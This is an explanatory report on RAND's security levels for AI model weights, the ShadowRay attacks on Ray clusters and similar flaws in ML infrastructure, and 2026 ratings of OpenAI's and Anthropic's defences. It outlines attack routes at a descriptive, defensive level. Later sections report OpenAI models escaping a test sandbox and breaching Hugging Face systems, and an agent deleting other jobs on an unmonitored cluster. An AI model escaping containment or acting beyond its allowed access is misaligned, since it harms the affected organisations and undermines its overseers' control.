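# RAND's security levels for AI model weights and what attacks on machine-learning infrastructure show

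## The RAND report and its five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. The weights of the largest language models fill terabytes of storage, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring. Copying data out of a system without authorization is called exfiltration. Companies that build frontier models, which match or exceed the best models of their time, have commercial reasons to prevent the exfiltration of their weights, and governments have begun to treat it as a national security issue.

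RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. The report lists 38 ways an attacker could advance toward the weights, estimates how feasible each one is for five classes of attacker, and defines five matching levels of protection, SL1 to SL5. The estimates rest largely on expert judgement. Recorded attacks on ML infrastructure (the schedulers, model servers, drivers and GPU clusters that companies use to train and serve models) provide separate evidence. One example is ShadowRay, a campaign that the security firm Oligo disclosed in March 2024. How much such attacks add to RAND's estimates depends on what the experts had already taken into account, and therefore on how RAND produced the estimates.

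### Why the weights

RAND (2024) gave two reasons for concentrating on weights. One is that a thief who steals them gets the results of the computing power, data and long series of algorithmic improvements that went into training. RAND cited thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4, with reported training costs of $78 million for that model and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is much cheaper, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) by RAND's estimate. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure of the model before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

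*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with the RAND report's lead author, who added that a developer's other defences stop working once the weights are stolen. The developer can no longer monitor queries, and a thief can remove trained-in refusals with some further training. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model would soon be obsolete. Nevo answered that it depends on the thief's purpose. A country trying to catch up might still gain years, and for someone who wants to do serious harm with a model, it makes no difference that the company has a better one a few months later.

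The other reason is that weights are easier to guard than the alternatives. A model's architecture is compact enough for an engineer to remember, and many employees need to know it. Training data often come from public sources. Weights are so large that copying them takes time and is easier to notice or block, although compressed copies still perform decently, so a thief need not take every bit. Most people who use a model also never need to read the full file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up, applied the same scheme to research know-how and found this difference. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can be passed on in a brief conversation.

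The RAND report leaves out attacks that corrupt a model without helping anyone steal it, such as poisoning its training data. It also leaves out models whose developers have released the weights, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. RAND counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that had already leaked, citing press reports about Mistral and Meta.

### How RAND made its estimates

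RAND interviewed 32 people: six information-security specialists from government, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. Its researchers also searched academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage. For each proposed attack vector (a distinct way to advance toward the weights), they looked for a case of someone using it successfully against a real system.

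A vector went on the list if it had such a case, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely. Several of the AI-specific vectors got in the second way. A few others were included because several experts vouched for them based on non-public knowledge. The evidence for the 38 entries is therefore uneven, and it is thinner than average for the machine-learning ones.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could debate one another. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. Some answered in ranges or in words, so the published figures are what RAND describes as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not arithmetic means. RAND disregarded an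 expert's view only when the record directly contradicted it, as when someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out several times.

### The attackers and their routes

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity, a single scale that runs from OC1 to OC5 and combines people, time, money and existing infrastructure.

| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget, up to |
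|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in varied professions | A year | $10 million |
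| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The classes describe operations, so the same group can appear in more than one. A skilled gang counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever happens to be exposed, and as OC3 when it spends months on a single target. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that matter most to them. OC3 includes both disgruntled employees, who have a great deal of access but little money or hacking skill, and outside criminals, who have more money and skill but little access. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same.

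The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- **Running unauthorized code** (four vectors). The attacker uses a software flaw to make a machine follow the attacker's instructions; when this happens over a network it is remote code execution. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which neither the vendor nor the security community knows about yet. Spies used four of them against the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky.
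- **Compromising existing credentials** (four). An intruder got into Uber in 2022 by deceiving chosen members of staff.
- **Undermining the access control system itself** (four). The hackers behind the SolarWinds breach forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud.
- **Bypassing the primary security system** (three). A stolen laptop held personal data on 17.5 million American veterans and service members, because a government employee had kept copies on it.
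- **AI-specific vectors** (five). RAND's examples include ShadowRay and a malicious package that found its way into a pre-release build of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and took sensitive data from the systems it infected.
- **Nontrivial access to data or networks** (three). The security firm ESET identified 17 families of malware, spanning 15 years, that used USB devices to reach networks with no outside connection.
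- **Unauthorized physical access** (seven). People posing as overnight janitors planted devices that record keystrokes at a bank in London.
- **Supply chain attacks** (three). The SolarWinds hackers corrupted a software company's update mechanism. About 18,000 organizations downloaded the result, according to Rodriguez and Harris, and the hackers then picked out more than 200 of them for further intrusion.
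- **Human intelligence** (five). The attacker bribes or extorts an employee, or gets their own candidate hired.

An attacker usually needs only one unprotected route to steal the weights, so money spent on software security won't protect a company whose night cleaners can reach the servers.

### What the scores mean

The scores for the five AI-specific vectors, with four others for comparison, are these:

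| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing flaws in the ML software and hardware stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Deliberate compromise of the ML supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Code execution triggered by a prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Model extraction (inferring weights from a model's answers) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model distillation (training an imitation on its answers) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
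| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported flaws without a full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Incorrect configuration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each score represents a range for an attack's chance of success: 1 means up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. For flaws in the ML stack, the chance rises sharply between the lone professional (20 to 40 percent) and the criminal syndicate (60 to 80 percent). Nine of the 38 vectors (eight by the count in RAND's text) score 1 for everyone up to OC3 but higher for at least one class of state operation, so a company that prepares only for criminals could reasonably ignore them.

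Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine-learning infrastructure is "shockingly insecure", more so than other software, and pointed to unaudited GPU firmware and sprawling dependencies. RAND's scores hardly reflect this. Deliberate compromise of the ML supply chain has the same five scores as compromise of any other code that a company builds into its products, and the same as finding and using a single zero-day. RAND notes that attacks on the ML stack may take less skill at finding flaws but more knowledge of machine learning. These differences could cancel out, and the five wide scoring bands would hide a modest difference anyway. Most of the experts agreed that they were very unsure about the AI-specific vectors, and RAND marked all five of these vectors as liable to change very rapidly. A record of real attacks could shift these estimates more than any others in the table.

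Each score estimates the chance that one operation using one attack vector succeeds, not the chance that somebody steals the weights. RAND counted an attack as a success if it directly advanced the attacker toward the weights, even if several further steps remained. Control of a random office computer with no useful permissions would not count. The assumed victim is an average technology company with only commonplace security, equivalent to SL1, so a better-defended company should face lower odds. The estimate also includes the attacker's willingness to carry out the attack. This helps explain the low scores for military takeover, which RAND thinks would not be very difficult for a state but would be enormously costly and likely to provoke retaliation. RAND is not quite consistent about who the attacker is. The note under its table refers to an arbitrary actor from the class, while the accompanying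 explanation refers to whichever actor in the class is best at that attack. The two readings could give very different numbers for OC3, which includes both insiders and hackers.

RAND also warns that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and *n* attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* = 0.2, the top of the lowest band, and *n* = 10, all ten attempts fail with probability 0.8^10 ≈ 0.11, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.89. Both values and the independence are assumptions made for illustration. Ten attackers who try the same company face the same software. If the 20 percent is really the chance that this software has a particular flaw, and every attacker who looks will find it, then the chance of success is 0.2 whether there are ten attempts or one. Real cases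 presumably lie somewhere between 0.2 and 0.89, and the scores alone are not enough to narrow that range.

Nevo used the same arithmetic for insiders in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. If a chief executive lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 percent sure of each one, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, a little over a third.

The more steps a theft requires, the less likely it is to succeed. If it takes three successive steps and each independently succeeds half the time, the theft succeeds one time in eight. RAND published no estimate for complete thefts, and one cannot be calculated from its scores without further assumptions about how many steps an attacker needs and how often they can start again.

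### The five levels

Each security level is the protection a system needs to thwart attackers of the operational capacity with the same number. For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark listing the measures it estimates to be the minimum, including all those from the levels below. RAND placed a defence against a given attack vector in the benchmark for the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Flaws in the ML stack score 2 for OC2, so defences against them belong in SL2. RAND did not always follow this rule, since prompt-triggered code execution scores 2 even for amateurs, yet the SL1 benchmark has no AI-specific measures.

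**SL1** can likely stop amateurs. It calls for the ordinary security practices of a modern company, such as access controls, multifactor authentication and software updates within two weeks or, in difficult cases, a month.

**SL2** can likely thwart most professional opportunists. It requires applying established good practice everywhere. The weights stay on servers and off laptops, staff log in with hardware security keys, and an outside firm tests the defences. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND names among the biggest risks to a system at this level.

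**SL3** can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders. The defender now has to assume that attackers already have some unexpected access, either as employees or through a zero-day. The company keeps the weights in a few central locations, lets even authorized staff reach them only through interfaces that make copying hard, and runs a programme to detect insider threats. SL3 is also the first level to require independent security layers, and it requires two. RAND considers a layer independent if the defender believes it would hold even if every other layer had failed completely. Testers try each layer separately, and the system fails the test if any layer fails.

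**SL4** can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state hackers. At critical points, the defender stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware. Purpose-built hardware enforces output limits, which cap how much data can leave the system in a given time. The company also adopts confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated even while processing them. The security team grows to about 100 people and can veto product decisions that would weaken security. SL4 needs four independent layers of defense because these attackers may hold many zero-days at once.

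RAND says only that a system at **SL5** "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. Weights not in production use are kept on a network with no outside connection, under protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret material. The benchmark has eight independent security layers. Some of the equipment did not exist in 2024, and RAND said that SL5 was not achievable then and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

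A hypothetical example shows why the layers double. If an attacker had a 50 percent chance of breaking any one layer and the layers were independent, the chance of breaking all of them would be 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four and about 0.4 percent with eight. Layers that share an operating system or an administrator are not independent, so adding more of them helps much less.

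RAND said in 2024 that the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that security teams should adapt them. They have still become a standard to some extent. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) says Nevo's work on weights set a security standard that many frontier labs now use. This is RAND's account of its own influence, and a lab can use the vocabulary without meeting any particular level.

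### Where the experts split

The experts agreed less about the higher levels. They agreed on SL1 and SL2, and differed only over details on SL3, where some wanted slightly more and others slightly less. On SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, most of the money spent on the top two levels is wasted. If the second is right, nobody can achieve the protection that SL5 is meant to provide. The benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are compromises between these positions, which is not apparent from the numbering of the levels.

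Experts split in the same way on several narrower questions. Some were sure that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. They were just as divided over output limits, which some considered a very effective safeguard with little downside and others considered ineffective and crippling to legitimate work. Opinions on model extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". The most controversial measures at the top levels were those that would do the most harm to productivity and company culture. Experts overwhelmingly agreed that well-built basic infrastructure matters a great deal and that confidential computing, though still immature in mid-2024, was the right next step.

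Asking experts was still a sensible way to study the most capable attackers. Many of the national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known incidents would understate the danger. People with inside experience can correct for that, but outsiders cannot check the correction, and those people disagreed with each other about OC4 and OC5, where it matters most. RAND thought its scores were more likely too low than too high, since states may have methods that no interviewee had heard of.

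The scores also describe 2024, and RAND stressed that the feasibility of some attack vectors might change substantially. The scores are better supported for amateurs, lone professionals and criminal groups. The experts' estimates for these attackers were much closer together, and more of their attacks become public, so anyone can compare the scores with what has happened since.

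## What recorded attacks on machine-learning systems show about theft risk

ShadowRay is the attack on ML infrastructure that outsiders know most about. Between September 2023 and March 2024, intruders took over hundreds of computing clusters running Ray, an AI framework that did not require a password. Oligo Security, which uncovered the campaign, called it the first known one to attack working AI systems through flaws in their underlying infrastructure.

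### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a computing task over a cluster of machines. Programmers can use it to train or serve the largest models, which do not fit into one machine's memory. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, says Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use it. A user can submit any program to the cluster as a job. Ray's job-submission interface had no way to check who was submitting, so anyone who could reach it over a network could run their own code on the cluster.

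In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale. The company fixed four and disputed the fifth, the open interface, which is listed as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale said that Ray is meant to run submitted code and that the documentation tells users to keep their clusters inside a controlled network. It planned to add authorization eventually, but considered the change complex and thought it could break existing systems. Oligo Security objected that official deployment guides and widely copied templates opened the control panel to every network the machine was on, so people could put a cluster on the internet without realizing it. Many people did run Ray outside a controlled network, despite the documentation.

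The dispute also made the flaw harder to detect, because many scanning tools skip flaws marked as disputed. Google's database of open-source flaws did not list it when Oligo checked. A security team could scan its systems, find nothing and still have an open cluster. The main databases now include the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and still listed no solution in May 2026.

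The earliest trace Oligo found is a remote-control connection from a Ray cluster on 5 September 2023, almost three months before the flaw became public. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, also gives September 2023 as the starting month and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors. The entry relies on Oligo's findings, so it is not independent confirmation.

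Oligo Security found a great deal within the intruders' reach:

| On the compromised clusters | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|
| Models in training or in use | Copy them, or alter their behaviour |
| Database passwords | Download whole databases, or encrypt them for ransom |
| Cloud accounts, often with full privileges | Reach customer data, source code and stored files |
| Login keys for other machines | Move through the rest of the cluster |
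| Access tokens for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models | Read private repositories and replace models |
| Access tokens for OpenAI, Stripe and Slack | Spend credit, drain payment accounts, read messages |
| GPUs | Use them for free |

Most of this table describes what the attackers could have done. Oligo actually saw them copy password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack), open connections for later use, and install software to mine cryptocurrency. One of their accounts ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power at stake might be worth almost a billion dollars, based partly on rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for a single machine. This estimate covers what the attackers may have controlled, and the victims' losses could have been far smaller. Oligo also sells software that detects such attacks, which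 gives it a reason to stress their seriousness.

### The attacks on Ray since then

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, reported that a different group was using the same open interface, possibly since September 2024. These attackers also mined cryptocurrency, but took more care to stay hidden. They kept processor use to about 60 percent and hid their GPU use from Ray's own monitoring. They used Ray's scheduling features to spread their software to every machine in a cluster, and they shut out rival miners on the same systems. Lumelsky and Elbaz thought a language model had written some of the code, judging by its structure and superfluous comments. When the hosting service GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025, they resumed from GitHub within days.

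By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand in the first investigation. Some accounts of the campaign wrongly give the larger figure as the number of compromised servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only that an unspecified portion were vulnerable or already compromised, and some of the rest were decoys that security researchers run to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz also describe the growth as tenfold, which would make the earlier count about 20,000, not a few thousand. The number of exposed servers has clearly risen, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

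A newer flaw, CVE-2025-62593, casts doubt on how well a trusted network protects the machines inside it. The flaw affected programmers who ran Ray on their own computers. A malicious web page or advertisement opened in Firefox or Safari could get past a check in Ray and run code on the programmer's machine, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail*. Attackers could also use the flaw against other Ray installations on the same network, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). None of these machines had to be open to the internet, because a browser inside the network loaded the attacker's page.

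Ray's maintainers fixed this flaw in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Federal agencies had three days to install the fix or take Ray out of use, one of CISA's shortest deadlines, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, called the listing accurate but did not identify the attackers or describe what they took, so the case is evidence of break-ins but not of any particular theft.

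Ray 2.52.0 introduced optional token authentication, which requires every machine and user of a cluster to present a shared secret. According to Ray's documentation, it becomes the default for single-machine clusters in version 2.59 and for all clusters in version 2.61. Tokens do not expire, so an intruder who copies one can keep using it until the operator replaces it. Ray's security guidance still recommends keeping clusters on a controlled network and treating tokens as an additional layer of security.

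### What kind of attack ShadowRay was

The victims of ShadowRay had installed the genuine Ray software, and it worked as its developers intended. RAND still cites the attack as an example of deliberate compromise of the ML supply chain. In that kind of attack, someone corrupts a component before the victim installs it, as happened with the malicious package in PyTorch's pre-release build.

Two other items on RAND's list fit ShadowRay better. One is the exploitation of reported flaws without a full patch, which describes the case well from November 2023 onwards. The other is incorrect configuration, which fits if one accepts Anyscale's position that Ray never belonged on an open network. The organizations that run the public catalogue have not settled which it is. They kept the 2023 entry but marked it as disputed. In December 2025 someone registered another entry, on the grounds that Ray's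 new tokens were off by default. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the catalogue rejected this entry because it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model.

The label matters because each one calls for a different defence. A company defends against supply chain compromise by checking that its software comes from the publisher and that nobody has altered it. Ray would have passed that check, and the cluster would still have been just as exposed. If the problem is an unpatched flaw, the company has to build its own barrier around the software or stop using it, because there is no update to install. If the problem is incorrect configuration, the company needs to find out which of its machines outsiders can reach, and keep checking as engineers set up new ones.

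Relabelling ShadowRay would also change the level at which a company should defend against it. Supply chain compromise scores 1 for amateurs in RAND's table, so under RAND's rule the defences belong in SL2. Both better-fitting entries score 2 for amateurs, which puts the defences in SL1. The lower level seems right because getting into any one open cluster took very little skill, even though the campaign's scale led Oligo Security to suspect an established hacking group.

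### Similar flaws in other software

Other ML software has had weaknesses like Ray's. RAND's examples include ShellTorch, a set of flaws that researchers disclosed in 2023 in TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models. In its default setup, TorchServe left its management interface open to anyone who could reach it, and further flaws let an outsider run code on the server. TorchServe now requires a token by default, but PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* warns that the project is no longer actively maintained and that no security patches are planned.

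Another of RAND's examples, LeftoverLocals, is a hardware problem. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple and other makers did not clear part of their memory between programs. In January 2024, researchers showed that one program could reconstruct a chatbot's answers from data the chatbot's program had left in that memory. The attacker already had to be running a program on the same GPU, and NVIDIA's GPUs, which most large AI clusters use, were not affected. LeftoverLocals is much less useful for stealing weights than an open Ray cluster.

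Two discoveries from 2025 are closer to ShadowRay in their consequences. ShadowMQ is a family of flaws in inference servers, the programs that run finished models for users. A malicious message from another machine could run code on several of these servers, including vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Developers had copied the same unsafe pattern from one project to another. NVIDIAScape, which the security company Wiz disclosed, was a flaw in the NVIDIA software that connects GPUs to containers, the compartments that separate programs on a shared machine. A malicious container could take control of the whole machine, including other customers' models if a cloud provider had put them there. The attacker does not need a server left open to the internet, since anyone can rent a container.

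These examples show that the problem recurs, but not how often, because researchers choose which software to examine. One company, Oligo, found ShellTorch, ShadowMQ and both Ray campaigns. A flaw that a researcher demonstrates is also weaker evidence than one that criminals use. Ray is not the only software with a flaw that attackers have used, though. SANS, a security training organization, reports that a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, has been in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws since 4 August 2026.

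### From a break-in to a theft

To steal a company's weights, an attacker has to get into its systems, find credentials that lead to the weights, and copy them out. ShadowRay is good evidence that the early steps can take little effort. The attackers ran code on machines that often held both credentials and models, and some of them kept their access for months.

The risk to a particular company is harder to estimate. RAND's scores combine the chance that the target has the weakness with the chance that the attacker can exploit it and is willing to. ShadowRay suggests that exploiting an open cluster is nearly certain to work, but nobody has published the share of companies that have one. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 2 percent do. An attacker who scans the whole internet would still find plenty of victims, but the chance that this route exists at a single chosen company would be only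 2 percent. The score for stealing that company's weights this way would then be 1, even though the attack is easy and widespread, and any other small share would give the same score.

Frontier companies are probably less likely than average to leave a cluster open to the internet, so for them software like Ray may matter more once an attacker is inside the network. Saglam acknowledges that every machine inside the trusted boundary is in effect authorized to submit work to the cluster. If the cluster does not require tokens, a dishonest employee or an intruder on one engineer's laptop could use that permission to move towards the weights. The internet scans behind the 230,000 figure would not detect a cluster that is reachable only from inside the network.

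None of these cases shows an attacker taking terabytes from a frontier company unnoticed. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw an attacker's connection stay open for 22 hours, about long enough to send one terabyte at 100 megabits per second. But mining sends very little data out of a network, so a victim who overlooks it might still notice a large transfer. The victims were also running clusters with no access control, and a company that makes that mistake is unlikely to watch its outgoing traffic closely. Better-defended companies could catch the same attackers much sooner.

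The record probably omits the thefts that matter most. Miners are fairly easy to find because they keep processors busy for months and connect to public mining pools. Oligo could read the attackers' commands in the job histories of open clusters. Someone who copied a model once and left would be much harder to spot. RAND notes that most advanced state-backed intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. It also cites an earlier RAND study that found a zero-day typically stays secret for five years after an attacker's developer finds it.

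The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose one in five successful thefts of frontier weights would become public. Hearing of none should then lower the odds that one has happened by only a fifth. If four in five would become public, hearing of none should lower the odds by four-fifths. The one-in-five figure is probably closer for states, because RAND's experts knew of many state operations that had stayed secret. The four-in-five figure may be closer for criminals, who often sell what they steal or demand a ransom for it.

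### How AI changes the 2024 scores

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported in July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models. OpenAI then said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

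RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that skill comes with people, time and money. AI models weaken that connection, because one person with a small budget can now get help from them that used to require experienced colleagues. How much each score should change depends on what the models are good at.

If AI models mainly help people exploit flaws that are already public, the scores for reported flaws should rise the most, mainly for amateurs and lone professionals, because top-priority state operations already have RAND's maximum score. If the models also help people find new flaws, the scores for the ML stack should rise too. A rise from 1 to 2 for amateurs would be enough to move defences against ML-stack flaws from SL2 to SL1. Better flaw-finding would also help defenders if someone still maintains the software and its users install the fixes. AI does little to make an attack like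 ShadowRay easier, since an open cluster needs no exploit, but it could let the same attackers target more clusters at once.

If AI speeds up exploitation, companies will also have less time to install fixes. SL1 allows two weeks to a month, whereas CISA allowed three days for the Ray flaw in August 2026. A company that met the SL1 limit would have been safe from that flaw, because the fix had been available for almost nine months, but it would still be vulnerable to attackers who can turn a newly published fix into a working attack within a few days.

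## How well AI companies are protected against state hackers

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to protect against criminal groups and insiders. Anthropic disputed the assessments, although it had acknowledged in August that its safeguards did not cover the most capable state attackers.

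### The December 2026 ratings

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that the newspaper did not name its two sources and that Reuters could not independently verify the story. Summaries of the story differ slightly on the rating. Faisal and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) both have "at or just below" SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, has "at or below" in the article but only "below" in the introduction to it.

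The difference matters more for protection against criminals than against states, because neither version puts the companies near SL4, where protection against ordinary state operations begins. A company just below SL3 may not reliably stop criminal syndicates or insiders either. It could lack one or several of the measures in RAND's benchmark, and these accounts don't list the missing ones.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has looked into both companies' defences, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the labs' spending on security does not match what they say about risk. She said they "could do a lot more" and should be required to.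 Only Rosen's statement directly supports the rating, since Neuberger's criticism of the companies' effort could be valid whatever level they had reached.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier in 2026, had already placed frontier companies at roughly SL3. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, talked to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs and found security that The Washington Times (2024) described as "pitiful".

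Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. If so, the reviewers could not have tested each security layer separately, as SL3 requires. They may have rated the company too low by missing defences it keeps secret, or too high by missing lapses. The reply is therefore a good reason to trust the rating less, but not to think the company is more secure than the reviewers said.

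### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic has its own security standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is easily confused with RAND's SL3. When Anthropic introduced the measures in May 2025, it described them as protecting weights against non-state attackers. Anthropic promises controls against "basic" insider risk, but its policy excludes sophisticated insiders and anyone a state has compromised. SL3 covers lone insiders as well as criminals, so a company could meet ASL-3 without fully meeting SL3, depending on how sophisticated an insider RAND had in mind.

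Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, repeats these limits. It places sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days out of scope, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the security blogger Faisal. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. Faisal reports that the company says it is investing heavily in becoming able to do so.

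The blogger lists ten controls from the report's appendix on weight security:

- output limits
- approval by two people for access to the weights
- a list of the only programs that may run
- hardware security keys
- authorization of individual devices
- restrictions on cloud storage locations
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
- separation of the network into segments
- central monitoring for unusual activity
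- refusal of privileged operations from unapproved locations

Several of these controls resemble items in RAND's benchmarks, but their names alone don't show which level a company has reached. For example, an output limit enforced by ordinary software is weaker than one built into the special hardware that RAND calls for at SL4. Anthropic also removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version and didn't say which six. Withholding the caveats makes sense because they would help an attacker, but without them outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

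Two incidents in the report raise doubts about how quickly Anthropic would notice an intruder. In one, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send queries to a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about the problem, but it learned from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could use the model but did not reach its weights.

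In the other incident, an employee ran AI agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources, where no automated monitoring covered them. Anthropic found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs. A spy quietly copying files would not have been noticed this way.

### How far outsiders can trust each kind of evidence

Anonymous sources can reveal a rating that a company would rather keep private. But readers cannot tell what the reviewers checked, or whether the two people read the full reviews or only heard the result. If both relied on the same document, the second source adds little evidence.

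Anthropic's admission is better evidence about its own security than the anonymous ratings are, because a company knows its own systems much better and has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. The admission is much weaker evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose defences Anthropic has presumably never inspected. Self-reports are also less convincing when they reassure than when they admit a problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed how much the company had disclosed, presuming that it had not left out the worst.

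Outside reviewers with real access could do better than either. METR, which evaluates AI models, has had some such access. Anthropic gave it redacted passages and nonpublic evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered part of the company's February report. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Neither exercise examined how well the weights would withstand an attack by a state. thezvi points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

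Testers can show that a defence fails by breaking in. Even with full access, however, they could not confirm that it meets the top of RAND's scale, because a state might still break in using methods unknown to them.

### The argument that the companies fall short

The case against the companies' present security has three premises:

1. Capable states can run many operations, hold many zero-days and recruit insiders.
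2. RAND did not design SL3 to stop such operations.
3. OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or slightly below it.

If all three are true, neither company has the protection it would need against a capable state that set out to take its weights.

The first premise, including RAND's estimate that each leading cyber power can run more than 100 standard state operations (OC4) a year, rests partly on the judgement of experts RAND interviewed. If a state aimed two of these operations a year at the same company, and each independently had a 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success within three years would be 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74. The two attempts and the 20 percent are invented, but they show why a company that stops most attacks can still have its weights stolen.

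In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organizations, including large technology companies. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The group got into a small number of its targets. Anthropic (2026) later reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working. CyberScoop reported that one hacking workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If AI makes zero-days this much cheaper to find, attackers other than the best-funded states will be able to hold many at once.

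The evidence on insiders is more indirect. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider thinks spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. The hiring suggests that the companies take the threat seriously, but it does not show that any state has an agent inside one of them.

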